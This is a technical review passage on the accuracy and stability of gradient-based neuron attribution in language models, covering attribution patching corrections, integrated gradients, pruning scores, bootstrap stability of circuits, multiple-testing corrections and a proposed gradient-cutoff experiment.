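One cause of error is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector for each token, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. When a weight is very close to 0 or 1, small changes to the score hardly affect it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small weight α becomes large only once its score rises by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.0001, that is about 9.2. With only two tokens, raising the score by 9.2 would bring the weight to 0.5, but the gradient predicts that the weight would increase by only about 0.001.

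Kramár and colleagues correct the gradient estimate by computing the new attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes. The correction does not improve the estimates for neurons, which Kramár and colleagues score after the neuron's own nonlinearity because the metric is closer to linear there. A neuron can still influence the output through a saturated attention head in a later layer, and the correction does not account for that influence.

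The other cause is cancellation: when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other, a small error in either one becomes a large relative error in the total. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

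Kramár and colleagues proposed GradDrop to find such neurons. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates (with a small adjustment for the neuron's own layer). If the model in the example has 32 layers and the whole indirect effect goes through layer 20, blocking layer 20 gives an estimate of 2.0. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and the other 30 passes each give the original estimate of 0.02. The average is about 0.08, which is less than half the true effect but four times the original estimate, so the neuron moves up the ranking.

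AtP* combines both corrections. Kramár and colleagues tested it on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and verify the most important components. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives, such as patching components in groups, and AtP* improved on it. In the largest model, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons. For three of these neurons, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two ratios fit the cancellation explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

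GradDrop is less useful when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to individual prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that setting.

They also devised a check for components with large effects that the ranking missed. It sets aside the top-ranked components (1,024 in the published examples) and patches random subsets of the rest. For each component, it compares the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be. The check assumes that effects roughly add up, an assumption that redundant neurons violate. It would probably miss two redundant neurons, because if each subset includes a given neuron with a probability of 1%, both appear together in only one subset in 10,000.

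### Bends that arise after the neuron

Kramár and colleagues assessed how well attribution patching ranks components but did not report how close its estimates were to the measured effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured this error in models with up to 9 billion parameters, mostly for attention heads. They found that most of it comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change. The nonlinearity at the patched component is a poor guide to the error. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

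Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. With *c* for the second derivative of the metric with respect to the activation, the estimated fall in the metric is

$$m(h) - m(h') \approx (h-h')\,g - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(h-h')^2\,c$$

In the earlier example, the neuron's gradient fell steadily from 0.9 at an activation of 0.5 to 0.3 at an activation of 2.0, so the second derivative is (0.3 − 0.9) / 1.5 = −0.4. Attribution patching gave 0.45, and the new term adds ½ × 1.5² × 0.4 = 0.45, for a total of 0.90. This equals the true effect because the gradient changes at a constant rate. In the saturation example, the correction would fail completely because the second derivative, like the gradient, is 0 at an activation of 2.

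When the patch is large, one can divide it into several steps and apply the correction at each. The table shows some of Zhang and Wang's results. Each error is an average over the five components with the largest measured effects, given as a percentage of the range of measured effects. In the names task, the model must identify which of two people receives something.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
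|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for names in most models but hardly at all for facts. In Pythia-410M, a single step made the estimates much worse because the patch was so large that the curvature at the starting point was uninformative about the rest of the path.

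The problem is probably smaller for neurons than these errors suggest. Zhang and Wang report that a one-step correction reduced the error by 72–90% for attention heads and by 56–67% for neurons scored before their nonlinearity. The reduction was only 2–7% for neurons scored after the nonlinearity, which they attribute to the metric being nearly linear in those activations.

The same calculation gives a reliability score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. In the worked example both are 0.45, so the score is 1, which means the error may be as large as the estimate. In a test on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large. The score depends on both the gradient's size and how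 fast it changes, so a cutoff on gradient magnitude alone would not be equivalent.

### Erratic gradients and the steps of integrated gradients

A gradient can also be far too large. Take a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as the input goes from 0.5 to 1. Its slope is 2 and then −2. Passing the output through the same function again doubles both the steepness and the number of straight pieces. After ten layers, the output zigzags between 0 and 1 with a slope of 1,024 or −1,024, changing direction about every 0.001. No change in the input can move the output by more than 1. Yet for an input near 0.5, multiplying the input by the gradient gives an estimated effect with a magnitude of about 500 and a sign that depends on the input's third decimal place.

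In 2017, David Balduzzi and colleagues named this problem shattered gradients. They showed that in plain feed-forward networks, the correlation between gradients at nearby inputs falls exponentially with depth, until the gradients resemble white noise. Connections that skip layers slow this decline considerably. A transformer's residual stream provides such connections, so shattering should be much milder in a transformer than in the tent example. It should also matter less for neurons in late layers, because fewer layers separate them from the output.

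Averaging gradients along a path, as IG does, helps with both saturation and shattering, but a computer can evaluate the gradient at only a limited number of points. In the saturation example, five evenly spaced points ending at an activation of 2 are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4 and the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, while the exact integral is 1. With 25 points the score is 0.96. IG needs more points when the gradient changes more often along the path, and the ten-layer tent function would need far more than a few dozen.

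Conservation, the requirement that the scores add up to the measured change in the metric, is a partial check. In the example, the scores add up to 0.8 instead of 1, which shows there is an error. The check can miss errors in individual scores that cancel in the sum.

In Zhang and Wang's experiments with GPT-2, this error was 44.1% for attribution patching and 33.0% for IG with ten steps on a task that involves choosing a larger number. Their own correction reached 23.3% with the same number of backward passes, so IG had probably not converged. On factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, however, IG and the five-step correction had nearly identical errors, 40.6% and 40.7%. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller. Their estimates agreed with each other but not with the measurements, which suggests that the remaining error came from something other than the number of steps,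 perhaps from how the experiment compared the estimates with the interventions.

### Removing many neurons at once

Pruning a model removes thousands of neurons together, so even exact single-neuron effects can mislead, as in the redundancy example. In the 2026 conference paper *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues study this problem for a method that saves computation by switching off low-scoring neurons separately for each token. The scores come from the intact model, but switching off some neurons changes the activations and gradients in later layers, so neurons that seemed dispensable may become necessary.

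One solution is to recompute the scores after pruning each layer, but this requires many passes. Song and colleagues instead derive an upper limit on the error that removing a neuron causes in later layers, and add half of this limit to the neuron's score:

$$\text{corrected score}_j = h_j\,g_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|h_j|\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k g_k^2}$$

The sum includes all neurons in the same layer. The value of one half was chosen because the errors measured in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, clustered around the middle of the possible range.

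Song and colleagues present the correction as provable, but their proof needs strong assumptions. They assume that removing a neuron doesn't change the gradients in its layer, which rules out the saturation and backup behaviour described above. They also assume that the gradient-times-activation scores in one layer have the same total as those in any later layer. This holds when the layers between are linear, but not in general. For example, if a later neuron equals the square of an earlier one, the earlier neuron's score is twice the later one's. A third assumption, that removing a neuron shifts all later scores in the same direction, came closer to holding in Phi-2, where about 95% of those scores fell.

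The practical results are good all the same. On a question-answering benchmark, Song and colleagues measured the word overlap between the model's answers and reference answers, using a score called BLEU. The following results are for half of the neurons switched off:

| Model | All neurons active | Gradient times activation | Activation size | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 33.9 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 29.6 |
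| Llama 3 8B | 26.5 | 4.2 | 13.6 | 24.5 |

It is less clear why the correction works. The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer. If the gradients of the 10,240 neurons in a Phi-2 layer were all about the same size, the added term would be about 50 times as large as the original score. The ranking would then follow activation size almost exactly, but the corrected score did much better than activation size. The difference may come from a minority of neurons with very large gradients.

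BLEU is also a crude measure of whether the right neurons were kept. Llama 3 8B scored higher with 10% of its neurons turned off (29.3) than it did intact. In one published example, a model with half its neurons turned off answered a question about eating watermelon seeds with a single full stop. The results support using the corrected score to choose which neurons to prune, but they don't show that it predicts the effect of removing any particular neuron.

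### How straight the curves are in practice

*Whose Effect Is It?* still calls it an open question whether the first-order approximation is adequate, but there is considerable evidence that the approximation is usually good for individual neurons.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2025), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the right answer to a factual question. They tested seven models, from BERT to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The probability changed almost linearly with the shift, especially for small shifts. They called a neuron linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2. By this standard, 92–97% of the neurons were linear in six of the models, including 95% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 65% were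 linear in Qwen2.5 7B.

Zhao and colleagues call the slope of the fitted line the neuron empirical gradient. Its absolute value had an average correlation of 0.96 with the absolute value of the ordinary computed gradient, but with signs included, the average correlation was −0.43. They therefore proposed NeurGrad, which multiplies the computed gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with the measured slopes was 0.01 for ordinary gradients, 0.51 for integrated gradients and 0.73 for NeurGrad.

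The disagreement about signs is odd, because a gradient is the slope at the starting point, so on a nearly straight line it should have the same sign as the fitted slope. Measuring each shift as a change in the activation's absolute value, so that a positive shift makes a negative activation more negative, would give exactly NeurGrad's formula. The disagreement therefore seems more likely to come from a difference in convention than from a failure of gradients. If so, the correlation of 0.96 is the more informative figure.

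A correlation of 0.95 still allows large errors. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and shifting it by *x* changes the metric by *x* + 0.3*x*². Over shifts from −2 to 2, the correlation is about 0.95, so the neuron just counts as linear. The gradient at the starting point is 1, so it predicts that removing the neuron will lower the metric by 2, but the actual drop is 0.8. Zhao and colleagues also sampled neurons at random, and most neurons chosen that way have very small effects, so the few at the top of a ranking could behave differently.

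Gradient predictions also become less accurate when many neurons change together. Zhao and colleagues shifted up to 4,096 neurons at once by at most 0.5 each, and predicted the result by adding up the single-neuron slopes. The correlation between predicted and actual changes fell as they shifted more neurons, but stayed at 0.7 or above in both models tested, BERT and Llama 2 7B.

The most direct evidence comes from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), which compared the estimates for MLP neurons with exact patching in three models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, they counted how many of a layer's largest estimates they had to replace with exact measurements to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect. Subject-verb agreement took only 32 replacements, so the estimates for the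 other 14,304 neurons must have been very accurate overall. The names task took 2,416 and factual questions took 5,664. Gradients are evidently much more reliable for some behaviours than for others, even in the same model.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the errors of many neurons have the same sign on a single prompt, which makes them easier to correct. One can measure a small sample of neurons exactly, take the median error, and add it to all the unmeasured estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer, this gave an average error 11–26% lower than using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The sample has to include neurons with small estimates. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the highest-ranked neurons instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine tests.

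Errors can also recur across prompts. For attention heads in two Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues learned each head's typical error from a few prompts and used it to correct the head's estimated average effect on others. On factual questions, this removed 75–79% of the error in the averages, which was possible only because the errors had not cancelled out. On the names task, it increased the error by 52% in one of the models, probably because the measured prompts were not representative of each head.

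## How much do the scores change with the prompts used?

A neuron's effect differs from one prompt to the next, even when researchers measure it exactly. Most studies therefore average each neuron's score over many prompts, and the result depends partly on which prompts they use. This matters most for neurons near the cutoff of a ranking, where a small change in the average can move a neuron on or off the list.

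### Standard errors and the bootstrap

Suppose a neuron's scores on *n* independent prompts have a mean of *s̄* and a standard deviation of *σ*. The standard error, σ/√*n*, is the typical distance between this mean and the one that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean, σ/|*s̄*|, so

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{|\bar s|} = \frac{\text{CV}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

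If the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.5. Averaging over 25 prompts then brings the standard error down to 10% of the mean, because 0.5/√25 = 0.1. With a CV of 1, it takes 100 prompts.

A standard error of 10% is easily small enough to show that a mean isn't zero, but it may be too large for ranking neurons. Take two neurons with true means of 1.0 and 0.9, both with a CV of 1. If their scores vary independently, ranking them on 100 prompts will give the wrong order about 23% of the time, and on 1,000 prompts less than 1% of the time. A ranking of 458,752 neurons contains many pairs whose means are closer than this.

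The CV can be misleading when positive and negative scores nearly cancel, because it becomes very large as the mean approaches zero. The standard error itself is more useful for ranking neurons.

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling. The researcher draws *n* prompts at random from the original *n*, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the mean. After 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of the means estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of the means give an approximate 95% interval. This needs no further runs of the model if the researcher has saved the score for each prompt. It also works for quantities that have no simple formula, such as how often a neuron appears in the top 1%.

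Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that on the names task, 9.1% of the connections between components in GPT-2 had positive scores on some samples of prompts and negative scores on others. They therefore used the bootstrap to filter connections, keeping one only if its confidence interval lay entirely on one side of a threshold. But their formula divides the standard deviation of the bootstrap means by the square root of the number of resamples, which makes the interval too narrow. With the ten resamples they used, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean less than half the time. The filter still found circuits that performed the task better in all six combinations of model and task, but in four of the six, the circuits matched the full model's behaviour less closely.

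### How circuits change when the prompts are resampled

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied how variation in scores affects the circuits researchers build from them. They scored edges, the connections that carry the output of one attention head or MLP block to a later one. They used GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained to follow instructions. The tasks were the names task, subject-verb agreement, and predicting a year later than the one in the prompt.

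When every edge in GPT-2 small was patched on every prompt for the names and year tasks, the coefficient of variation (CV) of the exact effects across prompts was often close to 0.5. For attribution patching, which estimates these effects from gradients, it was often above 1, so a researcher who uses gradients often needs at least four times as many prompts for the same relative precision. The gradient estimates generally had a smaller mean and standard deviation than the exact effects, but the mean shrank more. The higher CV therefore comes at least partly from gradients underestimating the effects.

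Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 bootstrap datasets and used integrated gradients to search for a circuit on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 72, the index is 72/128 = 0.56. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average index between pairs of circuits.

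| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
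| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small is less impressive because that circuit has only one edge. The averages are also not quite comparable, because the agreement task has no paraphrased prompts. Without the agreement task, the bootstrap average falls to 0.43.

Circuits from new datasets overlap more than circuits from bootstrap datasets, which is surprising. The bootstrap is meant to imitate fresh sampling, so two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. The experiments probably differed in some other way. On the names task, the bootstrap circuits for Llama 3.2 1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, while the circuits from new datasets disagreed on only 15%. It would therefore be risky to conclude from the table that paraphrasing matters less than resampling.

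Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven configurations with the most typical of the seven. On the year task, one circuit of 10 edges shared only 3 with the typical circuit of 28, giving an index of 0.086. Even if all 10 had matched, the index would have been only 0.36, so part of the difference is due to the circuits' sizes. On the names task, a circuit of 9 edges shared only one with the typical circuit of 6. But nearly all the circuits for that task disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts, and circuits that match the model more closely might be more stable.

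Most edges were left out of every circuit even when Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small on the year task. The 330 resulting circuits included only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, leaving out the other 98.6%. Only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. For two circuits of 100 edges, an index of 0.8 means sharing about 89. In the table, only the one-edge circuit reaches that level under the bootstrap.

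### How stable single neurons are

Standard errors work the same way for neurons as for edges, and in both cases a cutoff can turn small changes in scores into different lists. The CVs and overlaps measured for edges may differ for neurons, though. An edge from an MLP block combines the contributions of thousands of neurons, whose individual fluctuations may partly cancel, so its score could be steadier than theirs. But gradient estimates tend to be more accurate for neurons than for attention heads, which would reduce the extra variation from approximation.

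Direct evidence about neurons is mixed. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) ablated MLP neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and ranked them by how much worse the model then predicted the text of worked solutions to maths problems. Mishra split the problems into two halves and compared the rankings from each. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. It was −0.37 for groups of three, which is hard to explain as a real pattern and suggests that the figures are imprecise.

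Sampling variation is only part of the explanation. The median effect of removing one neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the 0.0001 that rounding errors alone could produce, so more prompts might not have helped much. Removing a group of 100 neurons usually made the predictions worse, while the 100 individual effects always added up to an improvement, and Mishra concludes from this that single-neuron effects cancel. But if each effect is smaller than the possible rounding error, a slight bias in rounding could produce the same pattern. These results also describe typical neurons, whereas most studies look for neurons with much larger effects, such as 0.01, which is 100 times the possible rounding error.

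Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when asked for a long list. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) scored the neurons in one layer on six such answers per model, using gradient times activation with the log probability of the repeated token as the output metric. For different answers to the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by an average of 10% in the smaller model they checked and 21% in the 31-billion-parameter one. Two random sets of 100 would overlap by about 1% or less, so the scores contained some information, but most of the top neurons for one answer were not among the top neurons for another. Some of the change may come from the metric, because the repeated token isn't always the same.

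*Perturbation Probing* (2026) altered the prompts in three ways and found that the lists of the top 50 neurons for a safety-related behaviour shared 31 to 36 neurons, a Jaccard index of 0.45 to 0.56.

Two rankings can be similar overall but differ at their ends. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, scored rows of the weight matrices in Llama 3.1 8B, each of which produces one output of a layer. With integrated gradients, the ranking from 8 text samples had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from 128. But when they used each ranking to choose 10% of the rows, the two sets had a Jaccard index of only 0.57. With 64 samples instead of 8, the index was 0.83, though this probably overstates the stability, since those 64 were also among the 128. They also found that ranking by activation size was extremely stable but very bad at identifying which rows the model could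 do without, so a stable ranking isn't necessarily correct.

### What more prompts cannot fix

Averaging over more prompts reduces sampling variation but not systematic approximation error. Suppose a neuron's true average effect is 0.5, and its gradient estimates have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 prompts, the estimated mean is about 0.30 with a standard error of 0.03. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.003, and the 95% interval, from about 0.294 to 0.306, excludes the true value. This kind of error occurs in practice. Gradient estimates for the edges in GPT-2 small were too small on average.

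Better estimates can sometimes reduce sampling variation as well. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) replaced IG-inputs with conductance and compared the circuits found on four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000. The conductance circuits overlapped from set to set at least as much as the IG-inputs circuits, and often more.

Variation between prompts can also be real rather than noise. Suppose a neuron scores 2.0 on one prompt in ten, whenever a phrase separates the subject from the verb, and 0 on all the others. Its mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so its CV is 3, and reducing the standard error to 10% of the mean would take 900 prompts. Yet its score is completely predictable from the type of prompt. Another neuron could have the same mean and standard deviation because its score fluctuates unpredictably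 on every prompt. Grouping the scores by type of prompt would distinguish the two neurons. A rule that keeps only neurons with high scores on most prompts, like the one Dai and colleagues used for knowledge neurons, would discard both.

Wu and colleagues found this kind of dependence on context in GPT-2 small. They built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts, which followed several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They conclude that a task people can phrase in countless ways may have no single circuit. Some changes of wording have a smaller effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test with reworded instructions for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the new circuit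 had a Jaccard index of 0.75 with the original, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for circuits from two halves of the same data. Rewording an instruction probably changes the computation less than altering the sentence the model has to process.

Templates also affect the standard error, because prompts that share a template aren't independent. Suppose a neuron's average score varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its scores within each template vary by another 0.5. For 300 prompts from three templates, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.04. The correct value is

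$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{3} + \frac{0.5^2}{300}} \approx 0.29$$

which is about seven times as large. Adding more prompts from the same three templates would barely help, while spreading the 300 prompts over 30 templates would lower the standard error to about 0.10. A bootstrap should likewise resample whole templates instead of single prompts, if the conclusion is supposed to hold for new templates.

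### Neurons that rank high by chance

If no neuron in Llama 3.1 8B had any effect, about 1,240 of the 458,752 mean scores would still be more than three standard errors from zero by chance. About 620 of these would be the high scores mentioned earlier, and the rest would be negative. The highest score would typically be about 4.7 standard errors above zero. If the researcher scored each neuron separately at ten token positions, about 12,400 scores would pass the same cutoff by chance.

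The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, each neuron's p-value must be below 0.05/458,752, or about 0.0000001, which requires a mean at least 5.3 standard errors from zero. A neuron with a CV of 1 would typically reach that with a few dozen prompts, but the neuron that acts on one prompt in ten would need more than 250. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) applied this correction to 98,304 neurons when comparing their activations on original and AI-written prose.

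Researchers who select thousands of neurons can usually tolerate a few mistakes. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the selected neurons. It sorts the *N* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kq*/*N*, where *q* is the tolerated share. It then selects the first *k* neurons. If *q* is 5% and the procedure selects 5,000 neurons, the cutoff is a p-value of about 0.0005, or 3.5 standard errors. If every score were pure noise, about 250 neurons would pass that cutoff, which is 5% of the 5,000 selected.

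Both corrections depend on accurate p-values, and with few prompts the normal distribution can understate how often extreme scores occur. Shuffling the labels avoids assuming a normal distribution. In the agreement task, a researcher can swap "are" and "is" in the output metric for a random half of the prompts. Gradient-based scores are proportional to the metric, so the swap only reverses the sign of each neuron's score on those prompts and requires no new model runs. After each shuffle, the researcher records the largest mean score in the whole model, measured in standard errors. A neuron passes if its real score exceeds the largest shuffled score in at least 95% of the shuffles. Shuffling preserves the correlations between neurons, so the threshold is usually less strict than Bonferroni's.

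These tests check only whether a neuron's mean score differs from zero. With enough prompts, a neuron that changes the logit difference by 0.001 will pass, so the size of the score and its interval are more informative than the p-value. Shuffling the labels also doesn't rule out that a method finds structure the model hasn't learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish, gives an example with film reviews. The researchers took a BERT model with random weights and looked for correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive. Many correlations were nominally significant, though the researchers would not expect them to survive a correction for multiple tests. A simple classifier trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance, and such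 a correction would not remove that result. The researchers recommend running the same analysis on a randomised network and reporting how much stronger the result is in the trained one.

Scoring the selected neurons again on new prompts is a more direct check, and it also corrects for exaggerated scores. Suppose true effects and sampling errors both follow normal distributions centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A neuron that scores 4 then has an expected true effect of 2, and will score about 2 on average on new prompts, because the highest scores tend to belong to neurons whose errors happened to be positive. Researchers should therefore report the score from the new prompts, with its interval, rather than the one used for selection. The new prompts should also use different templates if the conclusion is meant to apply beyond the original ones.

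An unstable ranking can still be useful if researchers test the candidates it produces. Lazaridis and colleagues used their scores only to find candidates, and chose the final edits by generating complete answers. In the smaller model, they switched off three neurons and tested the edit on prompts and random seeds they had not used to choose it. With the model's reasoning mode on, 2 of 48 answers (4%) got stuck in a loop, compared with an average of 13% when they switched off three random neurons in the same layer.

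## Does the size of a neuron's gradient show whether its score is noise?

One backward pass gives every neuron's gradient, so a rule based on gradient magnitude would take very little computation to flag unreliable scores. A researcher could discard the neurons on one side of a cutoff and trust the rest, but it isn't obvious which side to discard or whether a cutoff would help at all.

One view is that small gradients mark noise, because they would reveal neurons that are highly active but don't affect the output. *ProToken* (2026) takes this position. It describes a method for tracing generated tokens back to the participants responsible for them when several organisations train a language model together. Weighting each neuron's activation by its gradient made the tracing more accurate in all 16 configurations tested. The paper attributes this to gradients separating the neurons that contribute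 to a token from those that are merely active. The result supports multiplying activations by gradients, but it is little evidence about whether to discard neurons with small ones. It is also only indirect evidence about the effect of removing a neuron, because the test measured whether the method names the right participant.

The opposite view is that extreme gradients are a sign of noise. For example, the slope of the ten-layer tent function described earlier was far too steep to predict the effect of any sizeable change. Among several hundred thousand gradients, the largest are also more likely than the others to be large by chance.

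Another possibility is that gradient size alone is weak evidence of whether a score is noise. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains attribution patching with a neuron that responds differently to "key" and "keys". The neuron scores highly only if both this difference in activation and the gradient are large. On this view, the score is the product of the two, and neither alone can show whether it is accurate.

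### How gradient size relates to error

The idea that small gradients are less reliable is partly true. Suppose patching lowers the activations of two neurons by 1.5 each, and their gradients are 0.3 and 3.0. Attribution patching estimates their effects as 0.45 and 4.5. If the second derivative is −0.4 for both, the curvature adds ½ × 1.5² × 0.4 = 0.45 to each, so the true effects are 0.9 and 4.95. The same 0.45 error is 50% of the true effect for the neuron with the small gradient, but only 9% for the other.

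This doesn't justify dropping the neuron with the small gradient. Its score was too low, and dropping it would treat an effect of 0.9 as zero. The saturated neuron in the earlier example is a more extreme case, with a gradient of zero and a true effect of 1. The comparison between the two neurons also assumes that they have the same curvature. If neurons with steeper gradients also had more curvature, the difference in relative error could disappear or reverse.

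Sampling variation has no fixed relationship to gradient size either. A neuron's gradient can be small and steady, such as 0.03 on every prompt, or large and unsteady, such as 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half. As with scores, the average magnitude in the second case depends on the order of operations. It is 3 if the absolute value is taken before averaging and 0 if it is taken after, so any cutoff has to specify the order.

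### A gradient threshold test

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a gradient cutoff makes neuron scores in language models more reliable. The following design is therefore a proposal, although researchers have used most of its parts separately.

1. Choose a model, an output metric and two sets of prompts with different templates. On the first set, compute each neuron's attribution score and the average absolute value of its gradient.
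2. Choose the cutoffs before looking at any results. For example, one could drop the 10%, 25% or 50% of neurons with the smallest gradients, and separately the 0.1%, 1% or 10% with the largest.
3. For each cutoff, remove the neurons on one side from the ranking. The model itself stays intact.
4. Ablate a sample of the remaining neurons one at a time, and compare the measured effects with the scores.
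5. Score the remaining neurons again on the second set of prompts, and compare the two rankings.
6. Build a circuit of fixed size, such as the 200 highest-scoring neurons that remain, and measure its faithfulness on the second set.

Ablating all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would be too slow, but a sample of 9,600 is enough, with 30 neurons taken from each tenth of the gradient range in each of the 32 layers. This sample properly covers neurons with small gradients, unlike the procedure of Kramár and colleagues, which starts with the highest estimates.

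The correlation between scores and true effects can rise without any score becoming more accurate. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 in half of the neurons and 0.1 in the other half, and every score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is then about 0.82. Dropping the half with small effects raises it to 0.89, but the errors in the remaining scores are unchanged. A researcher should therefore report the average absolute error as well as the correlation.

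Faithfulness can mislead in the other direction. Neurons with very small gradients rarely reach the top 200, so dropping them may leave the circuit unchanged. The unchanged faithfulness score would then look like evidence that the dropped neurons were unimportant, even though they were never in the tested circuit. Reporting how many of the 200 neurons changed would help readers recognize this case.

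The three hypotheses make different predictions about how the remaining scores would compare with those left by a suitable control:

| Hypothesis | After dropping the smallest gradients | After dropping the largest gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Small gradients mark noise | Smaller errors and a more stable ranking, with equal or better faithfulness | Larger errors and a less stable ranking |
| Extreme gradients mark noise | Little improvement | Smaller errors and a more stable ranking, with equal or better faithfulness |
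| Size alone says little | No consistent difference from the control | No consistent difference from the control |

The predictions could also differ by type of noise. For example, dropping the largest gradients might make the ranking more stable but leave the approximation error unchanged.

### What the test has to control for

The simplest control is to drop the same number of neurons at random. Without it, researchers can't tell the effect of the cutoff from the effect of having fewer neurons to rank.

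The cutoffs should also apply separately within each layer. Gradients can differ systematically between layers, so a single cutoff for the whole model could mostly select layers instead of unreliable neurons. Pruning studies disagree about which approach works better. Song and colleagues found that keeping the same percentage of neurons in every layer of Phi-2 always worked better than using one threshold for the whole model. They attribute this to their corrected score, whose size varies between layers. Akhauri, AbouElhamayed and colleagues (2024), in *ShadowLLM*, generally got better results from a single ranking across OPT-1.3B, because some layers matter more than others and equal quotas force the removal of important components. Cutoffs within layers are the better choice for a threshold test because it is meant to find unreliable scores, not layers the model can do without.

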